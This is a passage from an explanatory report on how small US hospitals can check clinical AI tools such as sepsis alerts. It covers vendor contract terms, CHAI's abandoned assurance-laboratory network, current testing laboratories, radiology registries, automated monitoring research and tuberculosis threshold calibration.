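| Update notice | At least 30 days' warning, with the old and new versions' results on the same past cases | A harmful update or a changed threshold |
| Case lookup | For each confirmed case that the hospital submits, whether and when an alert appeared | Missed patients and late alerts |
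| Fault notice | A call within two working days of finding a serious fault at any customer that could affect this hospital | A problem first seen elsewhere |
| Audit right | Logs and technical help for a tester of the hospital's choice, who may publish the results | Errors in the vendor's own figures |

The vendor should send the monthly report to a named clinician and manager, who should be able to understand it without training. It might show that the model scored all 250 patients in March, sent 14 alerts and lacked a blood count for 41 patients (16%), a share above the usual limit. The vendor should also call if a figure crosses its limit, because a busy manager may not open the report.

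The case lookup would remove the main technical obstacle to measuring sensitivity, because nobody at the hospital would have to extract old scores. The hospital's quality nurse would still have to find about five sepsis cases a month, including those diagnosed after transfer. The vendor could combine the lookup results from similar hospitals, with their permission, and check for a decline in sensitivity that no single hospital could detect.

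The contract also needs to set the terms of measurement, including the definition of sepsis, the alert threshold and any excluded patients. It should require the vendor to report how many septic patients had no usable score. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, an industry coalition, includes a field for how often to check each measure. The parties could fill it in and attach it to the contract.

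A warning is of little use if nobody can stop the software. The agreement should therefore give the hospital a number to call at night and a deadline for switching the model off. It should also let the hospital stop using the model without penalty if the reports stop or the vendor leaves a serious fault uncorrected. The vendor should accept liability for faults it knew about and did not disclose, since a hospital can't respond to a problem only the vendor can see.

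A 25-bed hospital may have too little bargaining power to get all of this, although several hospitals negotiating together could do better. If a hospital can get only two clauses, the monthly report and the update notice are probably the best choices, because they cover sudden failures and require information the vendor may already have. The nurse would then have to keep searching charts for missed cases. The hospital should also ask for the alert history before it signs.

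## Shared assurance laboratories

An assurance laboratory is an outside body that tests health AI products on behalf of many hospitals. A vendor can test its model on data from many hospitals but has an interest in good results, and a small hospital has too few patients and staff to check those results itself. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024), which the medical journal JAMA published online in December 2023, sets out the best-known plan for such laboratories. Shah, Halamka and Saria sat on the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. CHAI tried to build the network described in the paper.

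### How a laboratory would test a model

The laboratory would receive a model from a software company, an EHR vendor or the health system that built it. It would run the model on past patients' records and compare the predictions with what happened to those patients. Under CHAI's plan, each laboratory would hold data from its own part of the country. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* gives the example of a model intended for mostly urban Black patients, which a laboratory could test on new data from similar patients.

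Halamka and Cerrato's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* describes laboratory testing that would measure accuracy and bias, break the results down by patient group and study how easily clinicians could use the model. The laboratory would also simulate what would happen if a hospital with limited staff acted on the output, and would keep monitoring the model after launch. For a sepsis alert, the simulation could estimate how many flagged patients two night nurses could examine in time. Small hospitals need that estimate more than most, because even an accurate model is of little use if it sends more alerts than the nurses can answer.

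The results would go into a public national registry, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. A manager at a 25-bed hospital could look up how many cases a sepsis model caught, and how many false alerts it sent, among patients like the hospital's own. The hospital would not have to extract any data. In Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, compares the idea to Consumer Reports, which publishes independent tests of household products.

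### The case for testing centrally

Central testing can measure a model's performance much more precisely. With 1,000 sepsis cases, a laboratory could measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 3 percentage points. The small hospital in the earlier example could only place it between 47% and 71% after a year of counting.

A laboratory could also compare products fairly. Shah and colleagues note that published evaluations use different criteria, and that experts have made more than 200 recommendations for reporting a model's performance or describing its data. If a laboratory ran every sepsis model on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, a hospital could see which one worked best. Hospitals can't make this comparison from vendors' own figures, because vendors may define sepsis differently.

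Developers would find it harder to inflate a model's results if it were tested on patients whose data they had never seen. Obermeyer (2025), in *Obermeyer Written Testimony*, asked Congress to refocus the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how well models predict in representative, unseen data. He argued that this would simplify the agency's work and help small companies enter the market.

Shah and colleagues also wanted the network to cover models that no regulator reviews, such as those for early disease detection, billing and scheduling. They included models built into EHR systems. These are most of the predictive models in small hospitals, so a network that excluded them would have missed the products that matter most there.

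Shah and colleagues considered several alternatives. Each hospital could run its own laboratory, but Halamka and Cerrato warned that this would put smaller hospitals at a disadvantage. Large AI developers could run commercial laboratories, which Halamka and Cerrato considered ethically problematic. The government could operate national laboratories, or developers could be equipped to test their products locally. Shah and colleagues preferred a mix of public and private laboratories because there were so many different models and some testing had to be local. They suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

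### The plan for 30 laboratories

CHAI started with a much bigger plan. In March 2024, Anderson said he expected about 30 laboratories to open that year. By August, CHAI was promising the first two by the end of the year, and about 32 member organizations had expressed interest. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* says that CHAI would certify laboratories under ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories' competence, and that the results would be public. It also says the laboratories would complement local validation and help rural clinics without in-house experts, among others.

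Who would pay for testing was still undecided in October 2024, when about 80 people from CHAI's member organizations met in Las Vegas. Some thought developers should pay, at least for tests before FDA review. Others worried that developers who paid would expect a stamp of approval. A doctor from a large academic center thought the buyer should pay, but acknowledged that the quality of testing would then depend on a hospital's size and budget. The doctor also suggested splitting the cost.

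Who pays for an evaluation matters a great deal to a small hospital. Health Podcast Network reported that CHAI expected an evaluation to cost thousands of dollars rather than millions. Suppose one costs $50,000. If the developer pays and passes the cost on to 500 customers, each pays $100. If an independent hospital orders the evaluation itself, it pays the full $50,000 for information that the other 499 could use for free, so every hospital has a reason to wait for another to order it.

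Conflicts of interest drew more public criticism. Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, thought major universities would probably host the laboratories. Ruth Reader (2024) of Politico reported that startups and their investors objected because those universities develop AI themselves or work with large technology companies. Julie Yoo, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the reviewers' own products could compete with the ones they reviewed. Anderson replied that startups could join CHAI and help set the standards, and Halamka promised a sliding scale of membership dues.

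CHAI planned to require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest. A staff member pointed to manufacturing, where a laboratory may test its own products if it discloses its interests in great detail. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and a manager in a 25-bed hospital would struggle to judge how much it had affected a result. Companies and health systems also feared that a laboratory inside a competing institution would expose their intellectual property.

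Poorer hospitals were not guaranteed access either, because CHAI had not decided whether they would have to pay to see the registry. One participant in Las Vegas proposed that ten well-resourced health systems test products first and publish the results nationally, but those results might not apply to rural patients. Anderson said small rural health systems could become laboratories themselves. This seems unrealistic for a hospital with no informatics staff and 60 sepsis cases a year.

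Shamim Nemati, a professor at the University of California San Diego, objected to the method and preferred government-regulated trials at many sites, with each model fine-tuned at every hospital that uses it. Anderson answered that tests on old records would cost less. He was right about cost, but old records can't show whether an alert leads clinicians to treat patients sooner.

Republican lawmakers took up the startups' complaint. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the laboratories did not "pass the smell test" and showed signs of regulatory capture, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Two federal health officials who were nonvoting members of CHAI's board resigned in July. Miller-Meeks and three other Republicans later asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to reconsider its support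 for the plan, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism* (2024) reported in December.

### From testing to governance tools

The plan collapsed in early 2025. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Anderson attributes the collapse to a series of moments over CHAI's lifetime. He recalls talking with a hospital he calls one of the best resourced in the country. It was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to do the same for many more.

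Anderson did not name the hospital or break down the cost, so it is hard to tell what the money paid for. The figure may include staff who also build models or conduct research. It doesn't show that overseeing one sepsis alert must cost that much, since the chart-review routine described earlier takes only 114 hours a year.

Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep. He says CHAI assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, but found that they cared more about monitoring after deployment. The original plan already included monitoring, although CHAI had intended to start by certifying laboratories for pre-launch testing. His account is also based on conversations with CHAI's members. A large health system may feel able to test a product before buying it and worry more about the dozens it already runs, while a small independent hospital may need help with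 both testing and monitoring.

CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025, when Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead." CHAI introduced what it called assurance resource providers, companies that help health systems manage their AI tools. One of them, Signal1, sells a system for tracking these tools. Its co-founder described customers whose old processes would fail as they went from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. A 25-bed hospital does not have that problem, but to use the software it would still need someone to connect it to the hospital's records and read the results.

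These companies help a paying customer oversee its tools, while an independent laboratory would have tested a vendor's product for every hospital. According to one startup, some of them have revenue-sharing arrangements with CHAI, so CHAI may earn money when its partners sell more. In February 2026, CHAI told the companies to stop describing themselves as CHAI-certified, and it now calls the arrangement a partner program.

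### The attack by federal health officials

In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner opinion article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused large technology companies and hospital systems of using CHAI to stifle smaller competitors and refused to spend public money on assurance laboratories. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

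Their concern about companies judging their competitors was reasonable, and startups had raised it earlier. But they also wrongly wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate. O'Neill himself told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and meant to inform policy, not replace regulation. He also noted that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack, but Anderson said no healthcare provider did.

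CHAI had dropped the laboratory plan months before the attack, so the attack can't explain that decision. It did make federal funding unlikely, and that funding was the most obvious alternative to charging small hospitals or depending on vendors to test the products those hospitals use.

### Testing available in late 2026

| | CHAI's 2024 plan | BeeKeeperAI, Mount Sinai and Morehouse | American Heart Association and Dandelion Health |
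|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Any health AI | Heart failure models first | Models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions |
| Test data | Regional data at about 30 sites | Records from two medical schools | Dandelion's network of de-identified records |
| Who pays | Undecided | The developer | The developer |
| Publication | Public registry | The developer decides | The developer can share its report |
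| Test on a hospital's own data | Left to hospitals, with toolkits from CHAI | No | No, but Dandelion can select similar patients |

BeeKeeperAI runs a secure platform on which a company can test its model on a hospital's records without the company handing over the model or the hospital handing over the records. In May 2025, CHAI certified BeeKeeperAI's partnership with the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that no model was being tested or awaiting testing at that time. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, gave no prices but said they would depend on the data, the time and the complexity of the model. He said a simple test might take a week or two and would not be particularly expensive. As of December 2026, the partnership does not appear to have published results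 for any model.

CHAI let the vendor decide whether to publish, which undermines the purpose of a registry. Mount Sinai's medical school has also invested in BeeKeeperAI. Both the school and the company have an interest in attracting developers, who may prefer a lenient tester, though the investment would not necessarily bias a test of another company's model.

The American Heart Association, a medical charity and research funder, announced its laboratory in October 2025. Dandelion Health, a data company, runs the tests, and a panel of experts reviews the results. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reported that "a few models" were awaiting assessment and that the partners planned to add post-deployment monitoring in 2026. The association now calls the laboratory AI TORCH and says it evaluates heart and stroke algorithms. Its description does not mention monitoring in hospitals.

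The American Heart Association's *Ultromics EchoGo Heart Failure Impact Analysis Report* (2026) shows what a hospital might learn from such a test. It covers software that examines a heart ultrasound clip for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, a condition in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but is often too stiff to fill properly. Dandelion measured a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 81%. The standard for comparison relied partly on a risk score based on factors such as age and obesity, so some patients may not have had a confirmed diagnosis.

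The report projects that a health system doing 70,000 heart ultrasounds a year would make 4,173 more timely diagnoses annually. Its assumptions reproduce that number:

Scans in patients without known heart failure ≈ 46,000

Scans expected to show the condition = 46,000 × 0.18 = 8,280

Additional timely diagnoses = 8,280 × (0.844 − 0.34) ≈ 4,173

The 34% is the sensitivity of ordinary diagnosis in a 2017 study, which used different patients and probably a different standard. The 18% is the expected share with diastolic dysfunction, in which the heart doesn't relax and fill normally. This doesn't always mean heart failure. The projection is therefore much less certain than its four digits suggest.

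A small hospital can adapt the calculation. If it does 1,000 scans a year, about 660 would be in patients without known heart failure, and by the same assumptions 119 of them would have the condition. The software would correctly flag about 100 patients and wrongly flag about 103. But if only 5% of the 660 had the condition, the software would correctly flag 28 and wrongly flag 119. The hospital would need to know its own rate to know which result to expect.

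The Heart Association states that the report is not an endorsement, certification or validation, and does not imply that the association has verified the software's accuracy. But in Ultromics' *American Heart Association AI Assessment Lab Report*, a company executive says the laboratory provides "clinically meaningful validation." The company also promotes a projection of 477 lives saved per 10,000 patients over five years, which comes from an economic model, not from patients treated with the software's help. Ultromics discloses that the Heart Association's venture fund has invested in it and says the laboratory operates independently of the fund.

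Other laboratories mainly serve developers and large institutions. Mount Sinai's *Governance and Safety* lists its own departments, startups, drug companies and academic institutions as the clients of its AI Assurance Lab. The UMass Chan Health AI Assurance Lab, which opened with the nonprofit MITRE in 2024, offers a simulation center where people can try a tool in realistic conditions. These trials could reveal problems that tests on old records can't, such as an alert that nurses misunderstand.

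Private certification has grown faster than testing. In the second half of 2025, the healthcare accreditor URAC and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, both announced AI certification programs that compare an organization's practices with technical and ethical standards. A certificate may show that a vendor has a sound process for monitoring its models, but not how many patients with sepsis a model misses in a particular hospital.

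States may provide another route. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* reports that a new Connecticut law calls for a plan for an AI sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision, and a pilot program with up to five independent bodies. The laboratories were supposed to provide proof that the tools work, but in Hughes (2026), *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Anderson describes the lack of such proof as the industry's biggest obstacle and now looks to state sandboxes.

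### Patients missing from the test data

A model that does well in a laboratory may do badly with other patients. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches* cites a study of three commercial AI products for breast screening, two of which had trouble maintaining their performance at new institutions. DAIC (2026) reported that a Mount Sinai model for people born with heart defects also performed differently across hospitals.

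Heart failure data from New York and Atlanta provide little information about patients in rural Montana. In May 2025, Anderson acknowledged that CHAI had no testing partners in preparation in the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest. Paying rural hospitals to contribute records, and paying technicians to prepare them, could correct much of this gap.

Dandelion offers a cheaper remedy, which is to assemble a test group that resembles a hospital's patients. A simple version adjusts the result for the mix of patients:

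Expected sensitivity = sum over patient groups of (group's share of the hospital's cases × sensitivity in that group)

Suppose a laboratory finds that a sepsis model catches 65% of cases in patients under 75 and 50% in older patients. If 30% of the laboratory's cases are in older patients, the model's overall sensitivity is 60.5%. In a small hospital where older patients make up 60% of cases, its expected sensitivity is 56%. The hospital needs to supply only the ages of its sepsis patients, and the laboratory has enough cases to measure sensitivity precisely in each group.

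The adjustment assumes that patients of the same age are alike in every other way that matters. Dandelion could match on more characteristics, but only ones that hospitals record. It cannot reproduce a laboratory that sends blood counts late at night or nurses who chart vital signs at the end of a shift. Adding patients to the central data set would not solve this problem, because it arises in the hospital.

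### Thresholds, workflow and record systems

A laboratory could publish a model's sensitivity and false alerts at every threshold, so a hospital would not have to rely on the one the vendor suggests. But sepsis models need very different thresholds in different places, and the best threshold also depends on how many alerts the staff can handle.

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a working example of combining central and local checks. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes a shared platform, run by the health organization FIND, that tests competing products on X-rays with known results, mostly from low- and middle-income countries. The World Health Organization still recommends a short local study to confirm that the chosen threshold catches enough cases and to count how many patients will need further tests.

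The small hospital could do only part of this for sepsis. A month in silent mode would show whether the threshold would produce more alerts than the nurses could handle, but it would include too few sepsis cases to confirm sensitivity. Hiring someone to run the local study wouldn't solve this, because the hospital would still have too few patients.

BeeKeeperAI's partners have already prepared a master data set, from which they select the data each developer needs. This makes testing fast, but preparation may remove the gaps, delays and inconsistent entries that a live model has to handle. A model that performs well on data from one EHR system may also receive different fields from another, or the same fields at different times.

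A better-funded laboratory could test with records from several EHR systems, including those common in small hospitals, and feed them to the model with the original gaps and delays. Some EHR vendors' models may run only inside the vendor's own software, so the vendor would have to provide a working copy. Even then, somebody has to check on site that the hospital has connected the right blood test to the right input, because the laboratory could not.

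*Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman and Reece, 2024) proposes borrowing from the regulation of clinical laboratories, which involves both federal and hospital-level checks. The comparison suits this problem well, except that hospitals employ laboratory staff to run blood tests, and many have nobody to check their sepsis models.

### Updates and products nobody submits

A test result applies to the version of the model the laboratory tested. If the vendor changes the model in June, a report from March may no longer be accurate. This is one of the easier problems to solve with funding, because the laboratory only has to repeat its test, provided the vendor supplies every update before release.

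Local fine-tuning is harder to deal with, because a laboratory might have to test dozens of versions of Epic's current sepsis model alone. It could test only the standard version, but a health system that had fine-tuned the model would then learn little about its own version.

No central test can detect changes in a hospital's patients or care after the model is launched. Detecting these changes requires the hospital to send data regularly, which turns the laboratory into a continuing monitoring service.

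Many products will never reach a laboratory because testing is voluntary, and a vendor with good sales may have more to lose than to gain. Blum said another validation "could create waves" for companies that had already started selling. Epic sold its first sepsis model without an outside test, and current arrangements would still allow this.

When vendors can choose whether to publish their test results, the published results look better than the full set would. Suppose 20 companies sell sepsis models, 10 have them tested, and the six with good results publish them. A hospital that looks up one of the other 14 finds no results and can't tell whether the model did poorly or was never tested. The registry could partly fix this by listing every test when it starts, even if the vendor later withholds the results.

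Public or charitable funding would cover vendors' costs but wouldn't remove their reluctance to submit models. But the Michigan researchers didn't need Epic to submit its model, because their hospital was already using it. A network of such hospitals could test widely used products without the vendors' cooperation, if their contracts let them share the results. Hospitals could also refuse to buy untested models, though a small hospital would have little influence alone.

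### Tools that write text

The laboratories now operating focus on models that predict or detect disease, not on tools that write notes and summaries. In March 2024, Anderson said the field had no agreed measures for generative AI. CHAI has since started an initiative to help organizations evaluate such tools, but PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports that the initiative serves public health agencies, not hospitals.

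Central testing could work well for AI scribes. A laboratory could record 100 acted consultations, each containing 20 facts that belong in the note, and play them to every scribe on the market. If a scribe left out 60 of the 2,000 facts, its omission rate would be 3%. The laboratory could repeat the test after each update, which no small hospital could do. The recordings would cost money to make, and the laboratory would also have to pay for new ones because developers might start tuning their products to the old ones.

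Accents, background noise and local ways of speaking would still differ from place to place. *Misaligned by design*, a 2026 article on primary care in the Nordic countries, proposes regional testing centers to keep evaluation close to the language and patients involved. Medicines agencies and other existing bodies would host the centers, which would try to provoke invented statements from the tools, audit data sets and monitor the tools continuously. An independent body, not the vendor, would control the process. Regional centers could include more dialects than a national one, but their tests would not cover a conversation in a noisy room in one particular clinic, so the clinician who was there would still have to check the note.

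### A result that nobody acts on

Suppose a laboratory finds that a new version of a sepsis model misses twice as many patients as the old one, and publishes this in a public registry. Someone at a small hospital has to see the entry, recognize the product and know which version the hospital uses. That person then has to persuade the vendor or a manager to change the threshold or switch the model off. None of the testing arrangements described here requires a hospital to act on such a finding, and a laboratory has no access to the hospital's settings.

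Funding could pay for someone to follow up. One participant at CHAI's 2024 meeting suggested that large health systems help smaller clinics keep track of their models. That help would be ongoing, whereas the laboratories sell individual tests to developers.

The registry could send warnings to hospitals instead of waiting for them to look. Each hospital would list its models and versions and name a nurse or manager for the laboratory to call when it found a serious fault. The hospital would have to update the list after every upgrade and give that person the authority to have the model's alert switched off that night.

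## Regional support, shared registries and automated monitoring

A hospital needs help for as long as it uses a model, so a one-time laboratory test is not enough. Four current US efforts could supply some of that help. The Health AI Partnership, led from Duke University, connects clinics and hospitals with experts. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI. PRECISE-AI is a federal research program on automatic monitoring. Several states are also using federal rural health money to set up support groups.

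| | Who supplies data | Who analyzes it | Who can act | Who pays | Small hospitals taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health AI Partnership's Practice Network | The site | The site, with advice from mentors | The site | Charities for the advice, the site for its tool | One community hospital, in 2024–2025 |
| Assess-AI | Radiology practices and departments | The registry | The practice | Unclear; practices join by contract | Unclear |
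| PRECISE-AI | Institutions working with the research teams | The research teams | Possibly the software itself | The federal government | None known |
| State support groups | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | The hospital | The federal government, for five years | Unclear |

### Mentors for five sites

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Practice Network paired experienced organizations, called hubs, with five sites that were each adopting an AI tool for the first time. Four of the sites were federally funded health centers in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and the fifth was a community hospital in North Carolina. The hubs included health systems, a law firm and an EHR vendor. They offered mentoring and office hours, and a coordinating team wrote a plan for each site.

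The tools included AI scribes, a model that predicts missed appointments, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, and a sepsis model. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) states that when the program ended in September 2025, three sites had piloted their tools and the other two expected to do so by the end of the year. It also reports that organizations' AI knowledge rose by 53% in surveys and that 89% of the site teams rated their own knowledge as medium or high.

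The people who ran the program reported these results, which concern adoption. They gave no accuracy figures for any of the five tools. Three of the tools had only just been piloted, so there was also little time to see whether a model got worse. In October 2025, Gulamali and colleagues wrote that an independent evaluation was under way.

The sites struggled to judge how their tools performed and to interpret vendors' data, and the hubs helped them choose measures. But a hospital without informatics staff also needs someone to do the measuring. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each site have a team that includes IT staff and analysts who watch for drift. They allow outsiders to fill some of these roles, so a 25-bed hospital could borrow its analyst from a hub. That analyst would need access to the hospital's data, and someone would have to keep paying for the work after the first year.

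The Arizona site faced other obstacles. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* describes North Country HealthCare, a group of 13 small rural centers unrelated to the Vermont hospital with a similar name. Its clinics had internet problems almost every day. During the program, it learned that its version of its record system would lose support in North America, and its chief information officer and compliance director both left. Mentors could review documents after the compliance director left, but they couldn't fix the clinics' internet connection.

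The network is also small. Mark Sendak, who then helped lead it, told Fierce Healthcare that the country has about 1,600 community health centers and more than 6,000 hospitals, and that over 90% of them lack the expertise and infrastructure they need. At five sites a year, the network would take 12 years to reach 1% of the hospitals. New hubs may be slow to appear, since the Duke institute reports that it spent a decade building its own team and infrastructure.

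Sendak now runs Vega Health, a company spun out of Duke to bring AI tools to community and rural hospitals. It had two health system contracts and one completed implementation when the institute published its report. A charity-funded pilot can't provide support indefinitely. A company can charge for continuing support, but if it also sells the tools, it has the same conflict of interest as any other vendor when it checks them.

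Gulamali and colleagues want governments to fund this kind of help before requiring hospitals to validate models locally. They argue that hospitals with few resources will otherwise be unable to use AI at all. The group includes employees of Epic, law firms and academic health systems, all of which could become paid hubs. Their argument is probably right about many hospitals, but if help comes first, some will run untested models while they wait. A state could avoid this dilemma by paying for help and advising hospitals to leave high-risk models off until it arrives.

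An organization that already runs technology for small providers may be better placed than a mentor. *AI in Safety Net Facilities* (Stoll, 2025) describes OCHIN, a nonprofit that serves more than 300 independent organizations, including some critical access hospitals. If such a network hosts its members' records, its analysts could query all of them at once and change an alert threshold themselves. OCHIN may not do this for predictive models, so a member hospital would have to ask.

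Other plans have only been announced. Healthcare Dive reported that CHAI and NACHC, which represents community health centers, would design an AI curriculum for safety-net providers. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Rural Health News by Topic* lists a statewide collaboration in North Carolina that received funding in September 2026 to help rural clinics and hospitals use AI.

### A registry for radiology

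AI that reads scans is easier to monitor than a sepsis model because a radiologist normally writes a report on every scan. A registry can compare the software's output with the report, so nobody has to search charts for missed cases.

The American College of Radiology says the Assess-AI registry collects AI results along with patient demographics, details of the scan and output from the radiology report. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* add that it tracks the imaging equipment, protocol and software version. The registry compares each site with national benchmarks and similar facilities, so a rural hospital can see how it compares with other rural hospitals. If the AI starts to disagree with radiologists more often at one site, the registry may be able to show that the change began with a new scanner.

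Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, which recognizes practices with the right structures for using AI but does not monitor models. Only four health systems were fully live in Assess-AI, the monitoring program, with dozens more signing contracts or setting up. ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, said that small and rural practices should have the same access as large ones, but the article gives neither a price nor the number of small hospitals taking part. The systems in ARCH-AI average about 44 facilities each, so the early participants were mostly large.

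In 2026 the college approved a practice guideline for imaging AI and published the registry's technical framework (American College of Radiology, 2026). Both could help a hospital that wants to copy the method, but the framework does not show that the registry has caught a failing model.

Comparing AI with radiologists can also be misleading, because agreement can rise when radiologists rely on the software and miss the same findings. Suppose the software misses 10 fractures. Radiologists who read the scans independently find eight of them, so the registry records eight disagreements. If the radiologists come to rely on the software and find only four, the registry records four disagreements, but the number of fractures that everyone missed has risen from two to six.

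A British project tested similar monitoring without gathering the data in one place. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes software that processed chest X-rays locally at two National Health Service trusts. The researchers ran two commercial AI tools on past X-rays and tracked changes in the images, changes in the AI's scores, and agreement between the AI and human readers. Most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix. The scores stayed stable for most findings. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other over three months. In live use, a rise like that could mean either that the software had improved or that readers had come to rely on it more. The project shows that the monitoring is feasible, but it was a simulation at two sites and did not test whether anyone would act on a warning.

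If an outside radiology group reads a small hospital's scans and supplies the AI, the registry's warnings may go to that group. The hospital would need an agreement that the group will pass the warnings on so that it can act on them.

Sepsis alerts do not fit this model at all, since no specialist writes a report on each inpatient saying whether sepsis is present.

### Automatic detection and repair

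PRECISE-AI aims to automate more of the monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds the program, said that doctors' intuition is the main way to detect a decline in a model's performance. ARPA-H also said that no models undergo regular testing during clinical use, but this is too strong, since many hospitals reported some monitoring in the 2024 national survey.

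ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* divides the research into five parts:

- extracting from patients' records what condition each patient really had
- monitoring the model, finding the cause of any decline, and suggesting or making a correction
- telling clinicians how uncertain a prediction is
- sharing data between institutions
- testing all of this independently

One measure of success is how long the system takes to detect a change that harms a model. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* lets each team define what counts as a decline, because some outcomes take longer to confirm than others.

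The first part would help a small hospital most. If it worked reliably, it could save most of the 40 hours a year that a nurse would otherwise spend searching charts for missed sepsis cases.

Automatic repair is still risky, though, because the hospital has too few patients to judge the model reliably. Suppose the software lowers the alert threshold whenever the model catches fewer than half of the sepsis cases in a quarter. The small hospital has 15 cases a quarter. If true sensitivity is still 60%, the model will catch seven or fewer of them about 21% of the time by chance alone. The software would therefore adjust a model that hasn't deteriorated almost once a year, and each adjustment would give the nurses more false alerts. The data sharing in the fourth part could reduce this problem, within the limits of pooling data from different hospitals. Until then, it would be safer for the software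 to propose corrections and a named person to approve them.

As of December 2026, ARPA-H does not appear to have published results from the program. A hospital can't plan its oversight around it yet.

### Setting a threshold for tuberculosis software

Tuberculosis programs in low- and middle-income countries already have a method for adapting AI to local patients. The software gives each chest X-ray a score, and people whose score is above a threshold have their sputum tested.

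No single threshold suits every product, software version and use. The Stop TB Partnership explains that a score of 30 from one product does not indicate the same risk as a 30 from another. Products also perform differently in groups such as older people and people with HIV. According to its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the World Health Organization (WHO) could not combine accuracy figures across products and reported ranges instead.

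The most thorough way to choose a threshold is to run a local study. TDR, a research program hosted by WHO, published a toolkit for such studies in 2021, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. The study team X-rays a sample of local people and records the software's scores. The team also tests the sputum of people with low scores to find cases the software missed. It can then work out what would have happened at each threshold.

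Here is an invented example with 2,000 people, 40 of whom have tuberculosis:

| Threshold | Cases found | Sensitivity | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 95% | 900 |
| 40 | 36 | 90% | 600 |
| 60 | 30 | 75% | 300 |

If the laboratory can handle 600 tests for every 2,000 people screened, the program would choose 40. The study itself needs 2,000 sputum tests, and its result is still uncertain. With 36 of 40 cases found, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 77% to 96%.

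Many programs can't afford this. The Stop TB Partnership lists three simpler strategies: set a threshold and leave it alone, adjust it when problems appear, or calibrate it repeatedly. Its *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Technology with Ultraportable X-ray Devices* gives a model for repeated calibration and a list of indicators to monitor. With any cheaper method, a program can't detect cases below the lowest threshold unless it also tests some people with low scores. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, developed a simpler approach for a screening project in Manila and studied whether it was feasible and acceptable there.

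A software update can make an existing threshold unsuitable. In a community screening program in South Africa, three versions of a product called CAD4TB were about equally accurate, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80, but the best threshold was 40 for version 5, 47 for version 6 and 20 for version 7. A program that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept the threshold at 47 would stop referring people who scored between 20 and 46, some of whom would have tuberculosis.

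If the program has kept its X-rays and sputum results, it can repeat the calibration without new patients by running the new version on the old images to find a new threshold. It needs a new sample only when the people it screens, or its X-ray equipment, have changed.

A small hospital could do the same for sepsis if its vendor agreed to run each new version of the model on the hospital's own saved cases. After two years the hospital would have about 120 cases, probably enough to show that an update has shifted the model's scores.

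The rest of the method transfers less well. A sputum test confirms or rules out tuberculosis in most cases, while the diagnosis of sepsis depends on a disputed definition. A screening program can enroll more people until it has enough cases, but a hospital has to wait for patients to fall ill. The organization that runs the screening can also collect the data, analyze them and change the threshold itself. A US hospital that depends on a vendor, a hub and a state office would have to coordinate all three to do the same.

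### What the regional extension centers achieved

The United States has provided technical help to small hospitals on a large scale before. In 2010 the federal government created regional extension centers to help small practices, health centers and rural hospitals adopt electronic records. The centers helped them choose a vendor, train staff, protect privacy and solve technical problems. The Commonwealth Fund put the cost at $643 million.

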